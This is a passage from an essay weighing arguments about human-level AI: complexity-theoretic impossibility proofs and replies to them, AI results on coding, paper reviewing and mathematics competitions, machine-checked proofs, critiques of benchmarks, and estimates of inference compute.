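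Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys", which look human only until someone tests them properly.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof goes wrong at the third step. He points out that Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour. The strings and labels in the puzzle can come from almost any source, and a method that learns human behaviour might fail on them completely. The contradiction arises only for a method that can learn from any data a computer can efficiently generate. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that, again under standard assumptions, no tractable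 method can learn from all such data.

Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with other things a program might learn. The mathematics doesn't refer to people, so the same proof would show that no program can learn to sort the photographs in the well-known ImageNet collection. Programs have done this since 2012. The proof would even show that no program can learn the trivial task of telling bright pictures from dark ones by their average brightness.

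Real data have structure that makes learning easier. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours, and a person's chess moves follow the rules. A learning method with suitable built-in assumptions, called inductive biases, can use this structure. Networks that look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture learn to recognise objects much more easily than networks without that bias. No bias helps with every problem, but Dr. Ingenia only needs one that helps with human behaviour.

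Someone might try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour contains problems as hard as the puzzle. People can follow almost any procedure with pencil and paper, including ones that encrypt a message so well that nobody can learn the pattern from the results. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps people write down. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, learning is impossible, but a person who had never seen the key couldn't predict the coded message either, so the failure doesn't show a lack of human-level intelligence.

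Guerzhoy's criticism of the proof is convincing. He does not claim that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he accepts that people may never find the right inductive biases. Proving that it is intractable would require a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough to show that it is hard to learn, and nobody has one.

### Children and evolution as test cases

Children learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples. If van Rooij and colleagues were right that no tractable method can do this, a child's brain would have to do something no tractable computation can. But they assume that human thinking is computation, and they accept that all of it may be tractable.

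They could reply that children inherit the right biases through their genome. That is surely true, but it doesn't support the theorem, because Dr. Ingenia can use any method, including one with a child's biases built in. According to the theorem, no suitable method exists, whereas the sensible worry is that one exists and engineers won't find it. Strictly speaking, children don't refute the mathematics, which describes how the work grows as situations become more complex and implies nothing about situations of any one size. But they make it very hard to believe that the mathematics describes the problem of learning to behave like a human.

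Evolution raises a similar difficulty, which Guerzhoy develops in a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026). Sceptics about AI usually assume that P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven claim that some problems are intractable to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Guerzhoy argues that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, and the Earth produced them by an ordinary physical process, then either this assumption is false or human language was an exponentially unlikely accident that people observe only because it produced them. He finds it easier to doubt the assumption than to believe in the accident.

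That choice is less clear than he suggests. Under Shulman and Bostrom's selection effect, observers would exist to discuss the accident however unlikely it was, provided that the universe has enough planets. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, and with good reason, since decades of attempts to find fast methods for the hardest problems in NP have failed. Anyone who accepts Guerzhoy's reply to the theorem can avoid both options by denying that producing language users is intractable.

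Evolution also had an easier task than Dr. Ingenia in one respect. It did not have to match anyone's behaviour, because human behaviour is whatever it produced. Engineers who want human-level intelligence have some of the same freedom. A machine that diagnoses illness as well as a doctor does not have to make the same mistakes. Even a valid proof that nobody can imitate people closely would therefore leave open whether a machine can do the work people do.

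## What artificial systems show directly

A machine that performs a task proves that physical hardware can do it. It also proves something a brain can't, which is that engineers can find a working design and run it on hardware they know how to build. Computers already play chess well, for example, so we don't need the brain as evidence that they can. We need it only for tasks that machines can't yet do, and that set of tasks shrank a lot during 2026.

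Success at separate tasks is not human-level intelligence, which requires one system that can do all of them. A machine's failure at a task is even weaker evidence about what can be built, since a later machine may succeed.

### Carlsmith's three sample tasks

In 2020 Carlsmith gave three examples of the cognitive tasks he had in mind. One was to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, write code that solves it. Another was to review a randomly chosen submission to the journal *Nature* within a week, about as well as an average reviewer. The third was to get a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a six-hour mathematics competition for North American undergraduates.

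The best-known test of the software task is SWE-bench. It gives a system a real problem report from a public Python project, then runs the project's tests on the code the system writes. Developers mostly reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that people had checked. OpenAI's annotators judged that an experienced engineer could solve about nine in ten of these within an hour. By early 2026 the best systems were solving nearly 80% of the 500.

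AI systems can now do much larger programming jobs too. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how its model Claude, working largely by itself, turned the proof of that theorem into code that a computer then checked from beginning to end. The work took 11 days and 13 million lines of code. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, so the achievement was in the programming.

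Current systems can therefore do Carlsmith's software task, at least when there is a clear way to check whether the code works. Landgrebe and Smith object that AI-written code often ignores the design of the larger system around it, which raises maintenance costs and causes outages. They also call these systems very effective when people carefully review the output. Companies also review code written by people, so the need for review doesn't distinguish these systems from human programmers.

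*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models directly with people on the reviewing task. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms written by the journals' own reviewers and by three AI models about 82 papers. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and well enough supported. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

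| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human, but their criticisms were more important. Part of this advantage may come from the models' limit of five criticisms per paper. Human reviewers had no limit and made nearly nine on average, which leaves more room for minor ones. This difference is less likely to affect the scientists' overall judgements. They rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human's in 48.6% of cases, and at least as good as the worst human's in 73.4%.

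That is roughly the standard of an average reviewer, which is all Carlsmith asked for. But journals had accepted all 82 papers, so the study didn't test whether a model can recognise a paper that should be turned down. Only two of the papers appeared in *Nature*, which rejects most of what it receives. Kim and colleagues also found that the models often misunderstood the conventions of a specialised field and lost track of material spread over many files. Different models tended to make the same criticisms, so three models are a poor replacement for three human reviewers.

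The start-up Axiom entered its program AxiomProver in the Putnam mathematics competition in December 2025. A proctor handed over the problems as each part of the exam began, so the answers could not have been in the program's training data. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved all 12 problems, but only eight before the exam ended. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that another program solved 11 within nine hours. The best of the 4,329 students scored 110 points out of 120, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*.

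AxiomProver missed Carlsmith's time limit, but its task was harder than the one he set, because it wrote every proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. One answer took 518 minutes and 2,054 lines of Lean, although the argument fits into a couple of paragraphs of English. Systems have also improved since then. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that two Chinese companies' systems got full marks on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems under a time limit. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. The best systems of late 2026 could very likely get a perfect Putnam score in six hours.

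### The case against benchmark scores

Landgrebe and Smith argue that scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, are poor evidence of ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped reporting in February 2026. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct code. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. This was probably due to contamination, meaning that the problems and solutions, which were public, had got into the training data.

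Contamination makes the score too high, while tests that reject correct code make it too low. About 82 of the 500 problems (16%) are flawed, so a system scoring near 80% may have been close to the highest score possible without contamination. The audit is a good reason to stop using the benchmark, but a weaker reason to think that the systems can't program.

Landgrebe and Smith also point to SWE-bench Pro, a later test that uses private code to limit contamination. Leading models solved about 23% of its problems when it came out, compared with over 70% on the older test. They acknowledge that the new problems are longer and harder, which explains some of the drop. A similar gap appears in mathematics. The system in *Goedel-Architect* (2026) solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems from 2025 but only three of six from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, held after all its models had finished training.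 Here too, the difference could be due to difficulty, contamination or both.

Another complaint is that models are unreliable graders. Landgrebe and Smith cite studies in which models that graded other models' answers favoured long answers and superficial signs of authority, such as citations. At the 2026 Olympiad, the system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) won a gold medal with 30 points out of 42, but the official graders gave only one point out of seven to each of two answers to which model graders had given credit.

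Companies can also choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and released only the best score. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. They say a bad test can't show either that a machine has an ability or that it lacks it.

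They are less careful when they predict that, if tests are constantly renewed, machines will fail on anything absent from their training data. First Proof is roughly this kind of test, with problems taken from mathematicians' current research. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in February one AI system solved about five of the first ten problems and another solved about six. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of a second set of ten in June. A system that couldn't handle new material would not get these scores.

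### Problems that nobody had solved

Contamination cannot explain a proof that did not exist before. The most famous example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, written as about 17 million lines of Lean.

Nobody could read a proof of that length, so its acceptance depends on Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written separate kernels in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

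The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their statement, which describes four checks. Experts had vetted the wording of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the file exactly matches the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, including some written by outsiders, accepted the file. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, added that no human understands the proof yet.

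Other results are much easier to check. In July Alpöge announced that Claude had helped him disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which said that polynomial maps satisfying a certain condition can always be reversed. The disproof is a single map in three dimensions. Readers can check it by calculating a determinant to confirm that the map meets the condition, then verifying that the map sends two different points to the same place. Liu notes that a proof checker verified the counterexample within a day, and that the two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, remains open.

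Landgrebe and Smith's criticisms apply to these results at only a few points. A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement matches the intended claim. That question was settled for the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians disputed it for the proof about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI released in September. Checking a proof with a kernel also doesn't reveal where its ideas came from. After OpenAI published ten machine-checked results in August, researchers in the field suggested that some of the key ideas came from their own unpublished work. That would be a subtler form of contamination, in which a new proof draws some of its ideas from existing work.

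Selective publication matters most for claims about reliability. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, after its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Even if every result is right, the success rate is only about 9%. About half the manuscripts were unverified at release, and OpenAI withdrew three within days because of a sign error. The low success rate would matter a great deal to someone relying on the model to solve a particular problem, but it matters very little to an existence proof, which needs only one success.

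Strictly speaking, the Riemann proof shows only what a mathematician working with Claude can do. Alpöge chose the problem and worked on it for about six weeks. But Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he wrote "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so Claude evidently did much of the difficult work.

A better reply for Landgrebe and Smith is that their argument is about complex systems, while mathematics is about as rule-bound as a subject can be. A machine could prove theorems and still be unable to handle a difficult negotiation. So the proofs don't refute their claim that no machine will have general intelligence, but they do refute the idea that machines can only repeat their training data.

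### How much computation a running model uses

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it uses each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOPs. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K2 model in 2025. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens a second, one running copy needs:

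2 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 100 = 6.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This rate, about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, is less than a hundredth of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. It is enough for any task that the model can do at that speed, and we can establish this without making assumptions about synapses.

The figure of 10^15 is meant to cover everything a brain does on cognitive tasks, including seeing and learning, though less computation might be enough for that too. The model's figure depends on the chosen speed and leaves out training and the extra work of referring back to earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that brains waste 99% of their computation.

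Hard problems also take many copies of a model running at once. The gold-medal system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* generated about 707 million tokens to produce its six answers, in two sessions of at most 100 minutes each. That is about 59,000 tokens a second, the output of nearly 600 copies each writing 100 tokens a second. If each copy were as large as Kimi K2, the copies together would need almost 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is more than Carlsmith's figure for a whole brain.

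### What machines still cannot do

People keep learning as they work, and a new employee is usually much better at the job after a year. In the interview with Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis lists the lack of continual learning among the main faults of language models. A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Engineers partly make up for this by having the model keep notes. In Danus, a system Liu describes, a team of AI agents keeps a shared record of facts they have verified. This works well within a project, but it is more like looking up notes than acquiring a skill. Brains can change their own connections while in use without losing most of what they knew, so they are still needed as evidence that a physical system can learn this way.

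None of the achievements above required a machine to move anything. Landgrebe and Smith think machines can never acquire practical skill, because people exercise it unconsciously and no suitable training data could ever exist. That seems too strong, since a robot can record its own attempts and learn from them. Dettmers's complaint that such data is expensive is more plausible. Nature also offers far more examples of physical skill than of mathematics, which only one living species can do. Thousands of species, with very different bodies and brains, can run, climb or catch prey.

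Hassabis regards asking the right question as the hardest part of science. That includes judging which hypotheses are worth exploring, and he said in the interview that AI systems did not yet have this kind of creativity. Reviewing a finished paper doesn't test it, because the question has already been chosen. He wants to see a machine propose a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis or invent a game as elegant as Go. His company's AlphaGo only found new strategies for Go. His other test is whether a system that knows only what was known in 1910 could discover general relativity, which also requires a new idea about what to explain. He said the answer was clearly no.

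Mathematical results from 2026 meet part of this demand. In May an OpenAI model used algebraic number theory to disprove a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and Liu writes that many mathematicians thought the method original enough for a top journal. So machines can find surprising methods, but people had posed this problem and the others. Axiom likewise says that humans usually pose the problems and machines find the proofs. Some of the gap may be because the ability to pose good problems is hard to test. A kernel can check a proof in hours, while mathematicians may take decades to find out whether a conjecture was a good one.

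In January, Hassabis said AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, but he became more optimistic during the year. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he expected AGI in about 2030, give or take a year, and said people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity". He was more optimistic because AI agents had become really useful and several advances had come sooner than he expected. The two statements are compatible, since he still thought a lot of work remained. He spoke at Stanford months before the Riemann hypothesis was proved. That proof would not pass his test, because Riemann had asked the question.
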